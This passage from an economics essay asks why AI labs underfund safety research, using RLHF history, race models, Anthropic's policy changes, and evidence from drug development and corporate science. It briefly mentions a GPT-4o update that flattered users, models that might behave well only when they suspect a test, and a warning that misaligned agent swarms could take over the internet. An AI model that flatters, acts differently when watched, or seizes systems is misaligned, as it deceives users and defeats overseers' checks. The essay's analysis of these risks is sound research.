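If clips A and B have equal scores, the implied chance that a person prefers A is 50%. The chance is 73% if A scores one point more and 95% if it scores three points more. The system was trained to earn high scores from the reward model while people kept comparing new clips. The researchers taught a simulated robot to do a backflip with about 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of a person's time.

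OpenAI later applied the method to language models. In early 2022 it reported that people preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained with human feedback to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. The company used RLHF in ChatGPT that November, and the technique soon became standard in commercial chatbots.

The 2022 result let managers compare alignment research directly with scaling, which is rarely possible. Judged by people's preferences, RLHF improved the model more than making it a hundred times larger did. A lab could also collect the comparisons within days. RLHF therefore fits the revised crowding-out argument as well as it fits the view that scaling pays for safety, because on both views safety work with a fast, trusted score should get funded. It is weaker support for the argument from frontier access, since Christiano and colleagues developed the method on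 simulated robots and old video games.

Labs have since changed both the source of the feedback and its purpose. With Constitutional AI, Anthropic replaced many human judgements with those of a model that followed written principles. Human approval also proved to be a flawed target. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because the model had begun to flatter users, after a training change that gave weight to their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Labs increasingly use reinforcement learning to improve models' mathematics and coding, with automatic checks in place of human judgements.

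### Work that customers cannot see

Users noticed the flattery, which gave OpenAI a commercial reason to fix it quickly. They would have much more trouble noticing a model that behaved well only because it suspected a test. Anthropic pointed out that a model that passes even very hard tests could be safe or could just be acting safe, and that telling the two apart seems "nearly impossible" without interpretability. Until something goes wrong, customers can't see the difference either, so they have no reason to pay more for the safe model.

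The commercial argument supports only some safety research, as Anthropic's division of its own research illustrates. Anthropic calls the development of better training methods, including RLHF, "alignment capabilities", and notes that these methods are often economically valuable. It uses "alignment science" for work that checks whether models are really aligned and whether the methods will keep working on stronger ones. Sales can support much of the first kind. The second includes interpretability and research whose most important result might be bad news. Anthropic wrote that if alignment proved nearly impossible, alignment science would be needed to build a strong case for halting the development of advanced AI, and a product team probably wouldn't fund that work.

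A reputation for safety may bring in some of the missing money, and Anthropic's share-offering prospectus presents safety as a draw for business customers. But customers who can't inspect the research are paying for the reputation, which a lab could maintain with visible safeguards and well-chosen publications. Scaling lets a lab afford the research that customers don't see, but doesn't give it a commercial reason to fund that research. If a lab funds it anyway, the more likely explanation is that its leaders and staff care about it.

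### Whether the need grows faster than the budget

A constant share is enough only if the need for safety research grows no faster than the budget. Suppose the need grows in proportion to C^b, where C is the lab's research compute. If b is 1, a constant share keeps pace. If b is 1.25 and compute quadruples each year, the need grows by a factor of about 5.7 a year while safety compute grows by a factor of 4. After three years, the lab would meet 35% as much of the need as it did at the start. To keep up, it would have to raise the safety share by 41% a year, from 6% to 17% over the three years. If b is 0.75, it could cut the share by 29% a year and still keep up.

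Nobody has measured b, and Anthropic gives reasons to guess either way. It compares supervising an advanced system to a novice trying to spot a chess grandmaster's bad moves, which suggests that the work gets harder as the system's ability outgrows the supervisor's. But it also expects larger models to have a more accurate picture of human values and hopes that well-behaved models will help with alignment research, both of which would make the work easier.

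Safety researchers may be shorter of time than of money. A lab that quadruples its yearly safety compute while halving the interval between models can use twice as much compute on the safety of each model, but its researchers have half as many months. An experiment whose design depends on an earlier result has to wait for that result, however many chips are free. Amodei now accepts a version of this objection, writing that Anthropic has always devoted a substantial fraction of its efforts to AI risks, but that investing in prevention is no longer enough and labs must slow capability gains so that prevention "has time to keep up". This is telling evidence that a growing safety budget may not be sufficient, because Amodei heads a company built on advancing capabilities and safety together.

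### Whether useful safety work speeds up capability

Critics go further and argue that commercially useful safety work makes the problem worse. RLHF turned models that were awkward to use into a product that millions of people wanted, and the revenue and excitement funded more scaling. Critics can also point to GPT-3, a project led at OpenAI by the future founders of Anthropic. Anthropic says that scaling laws justified the expense, but that the founders also wanted systems that could read and write, so that researchers could experiment with AI that engages with human values. A project undertaken partly for safety thus became one of the largest capability advances of its time. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Nolan that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic the company "most likely" to "get everyone killed".

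The damage depends on how much sooner dangerous models arrive because of the work. Suppose safety researchers complete 10 useful projects a year and have five years before dangerous models arrive, enough for 50 projects. If a new technique raises their output to 12 a year but brings the models forward by a year, they complete 48. They would still complete 50 if the models came ten months early. The loss is smaller if another lab would soon have found the technique.

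Anthropic replies that RLHF was worth developing. It says that Constitutional AI and its work on automated testing and debate would not have been possible without RLHF, and that proof that alignment makes models more valuable may persuade other developers to invest in safety. Christiano defended RLHF differently in 2023, arguing that holding it back would have led people to underestimate AI for longer, making progress slower at first but more abrupt later. Neither reply includes an estimate of the time gained or lost, so it is hard to say who is right about RLHF.

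In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says he believes that a leading company can pull the rest of the industry towards safer practices, but concedes to critics that being ahead "also accelerates the field". A lab can limit the acceleration by holding a model back. Anthropic did so in 2022, when it trained the first version of Claude in the spring and used it for safety research before offering it to the public. It began to deploy Claude only once the gap between the model and the best public systems had narrowed. But an unreleased model earns nothing, so a lab that relies on sales to fund its safety research can't afford to do this often.

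## The case that competition and spillovers are the cause

A lab that holds back a model can also lose customers to a rival that doesn't. On the third view, labs underfund safety research because of this pressure and because much of the benefit goes to outsiders, and they would do so even if the returns to that research were perfectly predictable.

Suppose the earlier safety project, which cost one unit and returned 1.5 on average, now returns 1.5 every time, while scaling still returns 1.10. The lab gains more from the safety project only if it keeps more than about 73% of the benefit. If half goes to rivals and the public, the lab gets 0.75 and prefers scaling, even though both returns are certain.

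### Knowledge that others can use

Economists made this argument about research in general before AI labs existed. Richard Nelson argued in 1959 that basic research contributes to inventions by many firms, so the firm that pays for it captures only part of its value. Arrow (1962), in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, argued that private firms invest too little in research because it is risky, because its owner can charge for only some of its uses, and because knowledge has increasing returns, since one more user costs almost nothing. He expected the shortfall to be worst in basic research, whose results mostly feed into other research.

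Only the first of Arrow's reasons concerns predictability, and people who believe in crowding out can cite it. But he thought a large company with many small projects could partly insure itself against risk, and he wrote that the "deeper problems of misallocation" came from the nature of knowledge. A buyer can't judge a finding without seeing it, and then no longer needs to pay for it. Employees who change jobs take what they know with them.

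All of this applies to capability research as well, since training recipes also leak. Knowledge spillovers can explain why a lab does too little research of every kind, but they bias the lab against safety only if it keeps less of the benefit from safety research than from capability research. It probably does, because a lab can keep a training recipe secret and sell the resulting model, whereas a safety method protects the public best if every lab uses it. Amodei has built a strategy on this that he calls a "Race to the Top", in which Anthropic publishes safety techniques so that other companies can adopt them. He says Anthropic also benefits, because some recruits join over its responsible practices. He asks them to tell the companies they turned down why they joined, and he says those companies soon take more interest in the practices.

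Uncertainty and spillovers are harder to separate than the example of the two projects suggests. Nelson (2006), in *Reflections on "The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research"*, stood by most of his old paper but thought he and Arrow had oversimplified uncertainty by treating it as if researchers could assign probabilities to outcomes. In many cases, he wrote, nobody had imagined the path that research eventually took. This kind of uncertainty also contributes to spillovers, because a lab can't easily charge others for uses of a finding that it hasn't imagined.

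### Harm that falls on others

The other spillover is specific to safety. In an earlier example, a safety measure cut the chance of a serious incident by four percentage points, which was worth $400 million to a lab that would lose $10 billion. If the incident would cost everyone together $300 billion, the measure is worth $12 billion to society, but the lab has no financial reason to spend more than $400 million on it. Amodei worries about damage on that scale, and wrote in September that a misaligned swarm of AI agents might, within 6 to 12 months, be able to take over the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A company can't lose more than it owns, so beyond some point its share of the loss shrinks as the disaster gets bigger.

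Removing the lab's rivals would not correct this, and it might weaken research in other ways. Arrow compared an inventor who sells to a competitive industry with a monopolist who invents for itself. Suppose customers buy 100 − p units at price p, and an invention cuts the cost of a unit from 60 to 50. The inventor can collect a royalty of 10 on each of 40 units, or 400. The monopolist's profit rises by only 225, because it sells fewer units and so saves less from the lower cost. The invention could be worth up to 450 to society, so both have too little incentive to invent, but the monopolist has less. Arrow allowed that a monopolist might keep more of the benefit of what it learns, which would matter for safety methods that rivals can copy.

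### A race between developers

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) models the pressure from rivals. In the model, n teams compete to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

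A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. At e = 1, losing to a rival is as bad as a disaster. When μ is large, skill decides the race, so a team gains little by skimping on safety.

Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All teams then choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team lowers s by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s·e to it, so it gains ε·s·e/μ. But the AI it wins with is now slightly more dangerous, which costs it ε/n. The two effects balance, and no team wants to change its choice, when

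s = μ/(e·n)

or at s = 1 if the formula gives more than 1. With five teams, e = 1 and μ = 2, safety is 0.4 and the chance of disaster is 60%. Halving the enmity cuts that chance to 20%. With two teams and full enmity, it is zero.

A team's precautions depend on what it knows about the teams' capabilities. If a team knows only its own capability, it takes fewer precautions the weaker it is. If every team's capability is public, the leader takes fewer precautions the closer the second team is. The formulas in *Racing to the Precipice* give these chances of disaster at e = 1.

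| What each team knows | μ = 2, two teams | μ = 2, five teams | μ = 8, two teams | μ = 8, five teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Its own capability | 33% | 67% | 2.1% | 1.6% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% | 12% | 27% |

More rivals usually make the race more dangerous. The exception is in the middle row at μ = 8, where only weak teams cut corners and a weak team is less likely to win against four others than against one. In the model, the race is always safest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Public knowledge of capabilities is usually the most dangerous, though it can be safer than private knowledge when both enmity and μ are low.

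Every team in this model knows exactly how much safety it gives up, so poor measurement can't explain the result. The model also shows why agreement matters. If five teams each have a safety level of 0.4 and one moves to complete safety alone, its chance of winning falls from 20% to about 3%, while the chance of disaster falls only from 60% to 58%. If all five move together, each keeps its 20% chance of winning and there is no disaster.

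The model is about precautions, though, and a research budget only partly resembles a precaution. In the model, safety slows a team down but has no other drawback, so a team without rivals would choose complete safety. The model also leaves out research that makes a system both safer and more useful.

Later work supports the 2013 model's result about the number of rivals but gives less reason to be reassured by secrecy. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues in which splitting an industry's resources among more firms shifts them towards speed. It also describes a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms choose how fast to advance, and hidden capabilities make it harder for them to keep to a slower pace. Teams in the 2013 model choose once and can't respond to each other, so they gain nothing from being able to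 check whether a rival is holding back. Armstrong and colleagues did warn, however, that secrecy could make agreements harder to reach.

The basic mechanism has some experimental support. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people chose between safe and unsafe development in a simulated race. Their unsafe choices depended on how the race was going, not on the level of risk or their own attitude to risk. However, the participants were playing a game and had no board or regulator to answer to.

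### When competition makes products safer

Competition can also have the opposite effect. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a market in which one AI provider sells access to its model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies with chatbots. A chatbot that gives customers bad legal advice costs its agency money in fines or lost reputation. The provider first decides how much safety training to do, then bargains with each firm over the fee. Each firm can add its own safety training before the firms compete for customers.

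A firm's cost per unit of output is

a + b/N^β

where N is the effective amount of safety data, b is the cost of having too little of it, and β determines how quickly more data helps. This is a scaling law for safety, so everyone in the model can forecast what extra safety training will buy. A firm's own data counts in full. The provider's n examples count only as n^ρ, with ρ below 1, because they are less relevant to each firm's business, but they help every firm at once.

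A safer firm has lower costs and takes sales from its competitors, so firms invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. With five firms selling fairly similar products (0.8 on Tsoy's scale from 0 to 1) and β = 1, each firm that does its own safety training reaches a safety level about 1.9 times the one that would maximise industry profit. But competition also reduces profits, and when there are few firms, adding another can lower the overall level of safety.

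The provider may invest too little because it has to bargain for a share of the value it creates, which is much the same reason Arrow gave. If it charges a subscription that gives it half of the gain, and ρ is 0.5, it collects a quarter of the safety data that would be best for the industry. As long as the firms still do their own training, they make up the shortfall, so the products end up just as safe but the industry pays more.

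Tsoy found that minimum safety levels never reduced investment. A minimum below what the firms already do changes nothing, and a higher one makes their products safer without leading the provider to cut back. A minimum for the provider's own model doesn't lower overall safety either. Very strict rules can cut profits so far that firms give up the model or the provider leaves the market. Tsoy assumes perfect enforcement and notes that Laufer and colleagues, using an earlier model with a single firm, found that weak regulation could backfire.

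These results don't contradict the race model, because Tsoy excludes catastrophic risks and considers accidents whose costs fall on the firms that sell the product. Tsoy also doesn't model a race between AI labs. In an extension with several providers, fees fall but safety investment stays the same. Competition seems to help with failures that customers notice and sellers pay for, and to hurt when firms win the market by moving fast and outsiders bear the loss.

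### Anthropic's commitment to pause

Anthropic's conduct offers a test of this explanation. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the first version of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, committed it to pause developing and deploying its models if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before they reached the next capability level. The company dropped that commitment in version 3.0, which Anthropic (2026) announced on February 24.

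Anthropic said it narrowed its safety pledge because, if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the world could become less safe (Shapero, 2026, *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*). Firstpost reports that the company also cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. An executive told *TIME* that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. The new policy opens with recommendations for the whole industry.

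This is good evidence that competition limits what a lab will promise, though it is also more comfortable for a lab to blame rivals than its own wish for revenue. It is weaker evidence about research budgets, because the old commitment governed when Anthropic would stop scaling, not how much it would spend on safety research. The race model supports only half of the company's argument, because a team that became cautious alone barely reduced the risk but didn't increase it. A lone pause would make the world less safe only if the cautious lab were doing something valuable at the frontier that nobody else would do.

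Nathan Calvin, who scrutinises AI companies on safety, included the change in a list of criticisms discussed in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026). He also listed Anthropic's $500 billion in compute deals, its heavy spending on speeding up AI research, and its comment that "you can't do safety from second place". Amodei replied that the policy needed the flexibility and that the compute deals were ordinary business. He also named steps that had cost the company money, including strict filters against biological misuse and a delay to its Mythos model. If he is right about the cost, a leading lab can still make some sacrifices for safety despite competition.

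### The call to slow down together

Amodei's September essay divides his proposals by who has to take part. Anthropic committed on its own to the first step, which is to give outside evaluators the same kind of access employees have. In the second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. The third would bring in authoritarian governments. So Anthropic is acting alone to let outsiders check its work but proposes to limit its speed jointly with others, which is what a lab that feared losing a race would do. Amodei adds that some forms of coordination between companies are legally difficult and would need government support.

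Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom but doubts that the industry should regulate itself. He points out that Anthropic is leading the AI race and preparing to go public. A company in the lead has an obvious interest in an agreement that preserves the current ranking, although that doesn't make the agreement a bad idea.

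Others think the plan is too modest. In his November essay, Amodei called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress. Because that is far longer than the American lead over China, he thinks it would probably require an international agreement. He wants to pause AI research as soon as possible and then negotiate. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts rather than argues that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

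### Where the three views part

The views give different answers to four questions about how labs would behave.

| | Predictable returns crowd out safety | Scaling pays for safety | Competition and spillovers are the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would a lab without rivals still neglect safety research? | Yes, its managers would still prefer quick, clear results | Not if it kept growing and its leaders cared | Less than now, but outsiders would still bear much of the harm |
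| Does safety spending rise when its results become measurable? | Yes, even if only the lab sees the measurements | Yes, especially if the results improve the product | Only if customers or regulators see them too |
| Does it rise with revenue? | Perhaps in total, but not as a share | Yes | Not if the lab needs the money to keep up with rivals |
| Would a protected budget help without agreement among rivals? | Yes | A little, unless it slowed the growth that pays for safety | Only if it cost the lab little speed |

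A rise in safety spending after a safety score is published would fit all three views, because the score gives managers the quick result they lacked and also lets customers choose the safer model. A score kept inside the lab would distinguish the views better. Revenue growth is similarly hard to interpret, because a lab whose sales are growing may also be pulling ahead of its rivals.

A protected budget reserves money or compute that managers may not move to another purpose. Suppose a lab used one to double the safety share of its research compute from 6% to 12%, with the same total compute and the same capability researchers. Under Greenblatt's formula, in which progress depends on compute to the power 0.45, its capability progress would slow by roughly 3%, or 11 days a year. A lab in a very close race might refuse to accept even that delay, but it is far shorter than a pause of several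 months. Competition is therefore a much better explanation for why labs won't stop alone than for why they wouldn't use a few percent more of their compute for safety research.

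## Whether firms neglect research with late or hard-to-measure payoffs

A bias against research with slow or unclear results might explain why a lab would deny safety research a few percent more of its compute, if rivalry can't. Economists have long suspected that firms have this bias, but it is hard to prove because projects that firms never start leave no record. A gap in a firm's research may also exist only because the science was too difficult or few customers wanted the product.

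Researchers can avoid part of this problem by studying cancer research. Doctors classify cancers by organ and by how far they have spread, so researchers can list the groups of patients that firms could have tried to treat, including the ones they neglected. *Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?* (Budish, Roin and Williams, 2015) uses such a list to test whether firms avoid research with late payoffs.

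### Cancer trials and the patent clock

A company that wants to sell a new cancer drug in the United States usually has to show that patients who take it live longer. If most patients would live for many years without the drug, the trial has to be long. Budish and colleagues compare two trials of prostate cancer treatments published in 2011. One trial, on patients whose cancer had spread through the body, took three years, and a private company paid for it. The other, on patients whose cancer had not spread, took 18 years, and the government's National Cancer Institute paid for it.

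A US patent lasts 20 years from filing, and drug companies file before trials begin so that a rival doesn't patent the drug first. A three-year trial leaves 17 years of protected sales, but an 18-year trial leaves only two. A 1984 law restores some of the lost time, up to five years.

Budish and colleagues put this into a formula for the share of a drug's useful life that counts towards the company's profit:

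share = (1 − δ)/(1 − ηδ) × (η^t − η^T·δ^(T−t))

Here t is the number of years from patent to sale, T is the patent's length, and δ is the weight society gives to a benefit next year compared with one this year, allowing for the chance that a better drug will have replaced this one. A patient company has η = 1, and an impatient one has a lower η. The table shows the share for δ = 0.95, with η = 0.97 for the impatient company. These values are only illustrative.

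| | Three years to sale | 18 years to sale |
|---|---|---|
| Patient company, 20-year patent | 58% | 10% |
| Impatient company, permanent protection | 58% | 37% |
| Impatient company, 20-year patent | 44% | 6% |

If the company were patient and its protection permanent, the share would be 100% for every drug. The company would still prefer quick projects, but so would society, since patients benefit from getting a drug sooner. The bias is how much more strongly the company prefers quick projects than society does. Expiring patents and the company's impatience can each create this bias, and each makes the other's effect worse.

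To see whether companies behave this way, Budish and colleagues matched a registry of US cancer trials from 1973 to 2011 with patients' survival records. They divided cancers into 201 groups by organ and stage. Cancers that had spread widely, with a five-year survival rate of about 10%, had nearly 12,000 trials. Cancers that had not spread, with a survival rate of about 70%, had about 6,000. Only about 500 trials tested ways to prevent cancer. Across the groups, a survival rate ten percentage points higher was associated with about 9% fewer trials, and adjusting for the number of patients made the relationship slightly stronger.

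### What happens when an early measurement counts

This pattern could instead arise because early cancers are scientifically harder to treat, or because patients with little time left are willing to pay more. Budish and colleagues tested these explanations with leukaemias and lymphomas, for which regulators accept a surrogate endpoint, an early measurement that stands in for a late outcome. A company can show that a leukaemia drug works by counting blood cells and examining bone marrow, without waiting to see how long patients live. In their data, surrogates supported 92% of approvals for blood cancers, compared with 53% for other cancers.

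Blood cancers had 112% more trials than other cancers with the same survival rate, or 59% to 78% more after adjusting for market size. Among blood cancers, unlike other cancers, longer survival did not go with fewer trials. Among the deadliest cancers, where a surrogate saves little time, blood cancers had about as many trials as the rest. This makes it much less likely that the difference arises because blood cancers are easier to study, since that should have led to more trials at every survival rate. Budish and colleagues estimate that shortening the wait by one year raises research investment by 7% to 23%.

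More research after a shorter wait doesn't prove that companies had been doing too little, because a government agency would also respond to a shorter wait. Comparing public and private sponsors helps address this problem. When the survival rate was ten points higher, publicly funded trials fell by 8.6% and private ones by a further 4.4%, so about a third of the private decline was in excess of the public one. Public money paid for essentially all of the roughly 120 trials that lasted more than 20 years and had a known sponsor. The comparison is imperfect because the registry listed no sponsor for about half of the trials, and because public agencies may deliberately fund what companies leave out. In that case the gap would still indicate underinvestment but would exaggerate the size of the bias.

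The history of prevention drugs fits this account. By 2011, US regulators had approved six drugs or vaccines to prevent cancer. Public money covered most of the cost of the trials for two of them, and the other four were approved based on surrogate outcomes. The cervical cancer vaccines, for instance, were approved because they prevented infection with the virus that causes the disease.

The delays may have led to many early deaths. Budish and colleagues estimated that if other cancers had had waits as short as those for blood cancers, five-year survival would have improved by an additional 13.2 percentage points on average between 1973 and 2003, or about 1.07 years of life per patient. For Americans diagnosed in 2003, that is around 890,000 life-years, worth $89 billion at $100,000 each (95% confidence interval $7 billion to $172 billion). The estimate also includes the benefit of getting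 good drugs sooner, which would exist even if companies had no bias, so it doesn't measure the harm from the bias alone.

Among the explanations that matter for AI labs, late payoffs are the one this study comes closest to isolating. It provides little evidence about research that is hard to measure, such as interpretability, because survival is an unusually clear outcome that takes a long time to observe. Budish and colleagues also did not separate impatience from the expiry of patents. If impatience is the main cause, the result supports the view that a preference for quick returns crowds out safety research. If patent expiry is the main cause, companies lose ownership of the gains too early, which is a spillover problem.

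A company that pays to find and validate a surrogate can't stop rivals from using it, so it has little reason to do the work. The federally funded Framingham Heart Study followed people for decades and identified high blood pressure and LDL cholesterol as major risks for heart disease. Companies could then win approval for heart drugs by showing that they lowered either one. Surrogates can also mislead. PSA, a substance that rises with the extent of prostate cancer, does not drive the disease, so a drug that lowers PSA may not help patients live longer.

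### Unusual molecules and unexpected money

Drug companies also choose between copying molecules that are already known to work and trying something unusual. Krieger, Li and Papanikolaou (2022), in *Missing Novelty in Drug Development*, measured how unusual a new drug candidate is by comparing its structure with those of earlier candidates. For two molecules A and B, the similarity is

similarity = (features in both A and B)/(features in A or B or both)

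A score of 0 means the two share no features, and a score of 1 means they have the same features. A candidate counts as novel if even its closest predecessor is quite different. Mevacor, the first of the cholesterol-lowering drugs called statins to win US approval, had a top score of 0.25. Zocor, approved four years later, scored 0.82 because it closely resembled Mevacor.

Novel drug candidates fail more often but look like better investments. Among drugs for the same disease that entered development at the same time, those one standard deviation more novel were 24% less likely to be approved, but their patents were worth about 10% more, judging by how the company's share price moved when it received them. A company that cared only about average returns should have wanted more of these projects.

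Krieger and colleagues tested whether companies were avoiding riskier projects because a failure might leave them short of money. Raising money from outside is expensive when investors can't judge a company's science, so a company may protect its cash by choosing safer projects. The test needed an event that made companies richer for reasons unrelated to their research. They used Medicare Part D, a programme that Congress passed in 2003 to help older Americans pay for prescription drugs.

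Some companies gained far more than others. Suppose firms A and B each sell two drugs, one that gets 75% of its revenue from older patients and one that gets 50%. Each firm has one patent with years left and another about to expire. A's longer patent covers the first drug, so its score for exposure to the programme is 75/(75 + 50), or 0.6. B's longer patent covers the second, so its score is 0.4. The firms have similar products and patents of the same overall age, but A can expect a larger windfall.

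In a sample of 270 firms, a one-standard-deviation increase in exposure led to 11% more new drug candidates. The increase came from novel molecules, and the number of close copies did not rise detectably. The firms that gained most also developed more drugs for children, so demand from older patients doesn't fully explain the increase.

The response came from companies with little cash relative to their size. Those with plenty showed no statistically significant response, although the difference between the two groups was not always significant. Most of these firms could have paid for novel research before the windfall. Krieger and colleagues conclude that the firms had feared running short of cash later. They add that the same fear can arise inside a company, where a division head may avoid risky projects for fear of having to explain a failure and ask headquarters for more money.

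Of the studies in this section, the windfall study best isolates the effect of uncertainty. *Evaluation and Learning in R&D Investment* (Frankel, Krieger and colleagues, 2023) found that novel drugs were also more likely than incremental ones to inspire successful drugs later. But the windfall did not make it easier for firms to capture the value of these spillovers, and it did not shorten trials. Difficulty capturing that value may help explain why novel drugs were scarce, but not why firms started developing more of them when they got richer.

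The study is limited by its reliance on chemical similarity, which is an imperfect guide to what a drug does. Crestor and Lipitor, for example, have different structures, yet doctors often prescribe one in place of the other. Krieger and colleagues also could not observe what each drug cost to develop, although novel candidates did not consistently need more trials or more patients.

People on both sides of the argument about AI labs can use this result. It shows that large companies may turn down uncertain projects with good average returns, as the crowding-out view requires, but also that extra money can correct this, as people who think scaling pays for safety would expect. The drug companies, however, could patent and sell whatever the extra research produced. A lab with a similar windfall might well spend it on unusual capability research, which it could also sell, without increasing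 its safety research.

### After a stock-market listing

A common explanation for short-sighted research is that investors press companies for quick results, and this pressure should increase after a company lists its shares on a stock exchange. But simply comparing companies before and after listing would be misleading, because a company may list just after its best invention. Its later patents would then look worse even if listing had no effect.

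Bernstein (2015), in *Does Going Public Affect Innovation?*, compared companies that went public with companies that applied to but withdrew. The two groups might differ too, because a company with poor prospects may be more likely to withdraw. He therefore used movements in the NASDAQ index shortly after each application, while bankers were finding out how much investors would pay. Many companies withdrew when the market fell. Those movements should have had little to do with the quality of a company's research several years later, except by affecting whether it listed.

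An invented example shows how this identifies the effect. Suppose 90% of companies complete their listing if the market rises after they apply, but only 70% do if it falls. Some years later, patent quality averages 64 for all the companies that applied before a rise and 72 for all those that applied before a fall, on a scale where 100 was the average before the application. The market changed whether the company listed in only 20% of cases, so those companies' listings must account for the whole 8-point difference. Listing therefore lowered the quality of their patents by 8/0.20, or 40 points.

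Stanford Graduate School of Business (2013) reports that the average quality of companies' patents, judged by how often later patents cited them, fell by about 40% in the five years after listing. Companies that stayed private showed no such decline. Almost a third of the planned listings withdrawn between 1985 and 2003 were withdrawn in 2000, when the dot-com bubble burst, so that year heavily influences the comparison.

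Bernstein also found that after companies went public, skilled inventors left and those who stayed became less productive. But the companies also hired new inventors and bought inventions from outside, so a fall in the quality of internal research does not necessarily mean that the company as a whole became less innovative. Another study, described in *Want your company to remain innovative?* (2015), looked at new products rather than patents. It found that companies launched more products after going public, but that these products were more conservative.

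Bernstein makes a strong case that listing changed research, but he doesn't show why. A listing brings in money, gives employees shares they can sell, and makes managers answer to new owners at about the same time. As Budish and colleagues point out, Bernstein also had no direct measure of how long projects would take to reach the market. His study therefore doesn't isolate the effect of lateness, uncertainty, difficulty of measurement or lack of ownership. It does have practical relevance to AI, because Anthropic is preparing to list. If listing affects a lab as it affected the companies he studied, losing experienced researchers may be a greater danger to its safety research than an explicit budget cut.

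### The decline of published science

Large companies once did a great deal of basic science in their own laboratories. AT&T's scientists invented the transistor, and Xerox's researchers built an early computer with windows and icons, although Apple and Microsoft made most of the money from that idea. *The decline of science in corporate R&D* (Arora, Belenzon and Patacconi, 2018) measured how far companies have withdrawn from such work by matching 452,297 scientific articles to the listed US companies whose employees had helped write them between 1980 and 2006.

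The average company that published at all produced about 60% fewer articles a year by the end of the period, while the average number of patents roughly doubled. Part of the fall in articles came from newer companies that had never done much science. Within the same companies, the decline was smaller, at about 20% a decade, or 25% for companies already publishing in the early 1980s. The number of articles fell most in the most influential journals and hardly at all in the least influential.

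Arora and colleagues then considered whether science had become more expensive or less rewarding for companies. If it had become more expensive, a company with a strong scientific record should have become more valuable, because that record would now cost more to build. Instead, for companies with established research programmes, the stock-market value associated with one publication fell from about $900,000 in the first decade to $295,000 in the second. The value associated with patents did not fall.

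Managers seem to have agreed with investors. In a sample of 26,884 acquisitions, buyers in the earlier years paid more for companies with a stronger publication record. Buyers in the later years paid nothing extra for publications but still paid for patents. Scientists at companies acquired in the later years also published about a third less after the takeover, while earlier takeovers had not changed how much scientists published.

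Greater secrecy doesn't seem to explain why companies published less. It should have reduced applied articles most, because these are the most likely to help a rival, but the decline was concentrated in influential journals, which mostly carry basic research. Science hadn't become less useful for inventions either, since companies' patents cited it at least as often as before. Arora and colleagues conclude that companies were getting less private benefit from doing science themselves. They list several possible causes without testing them, including tougher competition, pressure for short-term profit, and inventions becoming easier to buy from universities and start-ups.

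These results bear mainly on ownership. Investors continued to value patents, which give a company legal control of an invention, but lost interest in published science, which anyone can use, as expected from Arrow and Nelson's argument about basic research. The results don't rule out the other explanations, though, because published science is also slower and less certain to pay off than a patented invention.

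IBM offers rare evidence on how measurement affects research. In 1989 it changed its reward system so that scientists had to earn between 25% and 50% of their "points" through patents. According to a study that Arora and colleagues cite, patenting then increased greatly, while the number of technical disclosures, which described minor research findings, fell markedly. Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory of pay predicts this result when an employer rewards only some of the work it wants. But IBM was also telling its research units to become more commercial, so the points may not explain all of the change. The number of scientific articles it published kept rising until 1992 and then halved by 2006, which suggests that the new rewards did not immediately damage its more serious science.

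### Firms that do fund slow and risky research

Drug companies fund research even though its returns are late and uncertain. Only about one in ten drug candidates wins approval, the same odds as the invented safety project in the earlier examples. The average wait from discovery to approval is about ten years, and a 2014 estimate put the cost of each approved drug at $2.6 billion, including failures. Companies pay because a patent lets them keep much of the gain from a success. AbbVie used the profits from its arthritis drug Humira to put more than $200 million into an Alzheimer's partnership and another $250 million into work on brain diseases and cancer with Calico, a Google company. It made these investments even though treatments for brain diseases had a particularly poor record at the time.

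A company can also stop a drug project after an early trial, before spending most of the money. In the Medicare study, the companies that gained most added mainly early-stage projects. Few exploratory safety projects offer a similar chance to stop before most of the money is spent, as the earlier comparison of project reviews showed.

Investors may be more patient than their critics assume. Krieger and colleagues used share prices to study 701 drug candidates at 231 listed US companies, and found that investors valued patents on unusual molecules more highly, even though these drugs were less likely to win approval. A company usually patents a molecule long before anyone knows whether it works as a drug, so investors who ignored distant and doubtful profits would have given these patents little extra value.

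Share prices move for many reasons, so Krieger and colleagues also gave every patent a false date in the year it was granted and repeated the analysis 5,000 times. Only 2.3% of these runs produced an equally strong result in the same direction. The link is unlikely to be a coincidence, but it applies only to listed companies that had obtained a patent.

In the earlier example of two kinds of safety proposal, investors turned down both because they couldn't tell the good from the bad. Investors can make a reasonable guess at the value of a drug patent because it describes a particular molecule. Yet the drug companies still developed fewer unusual drugs than they would have with more money. Their caution seems to have come from the cost of raising money after a failure, or from managers' fears for their own positions, rather than from investors' dislike of distant profits.

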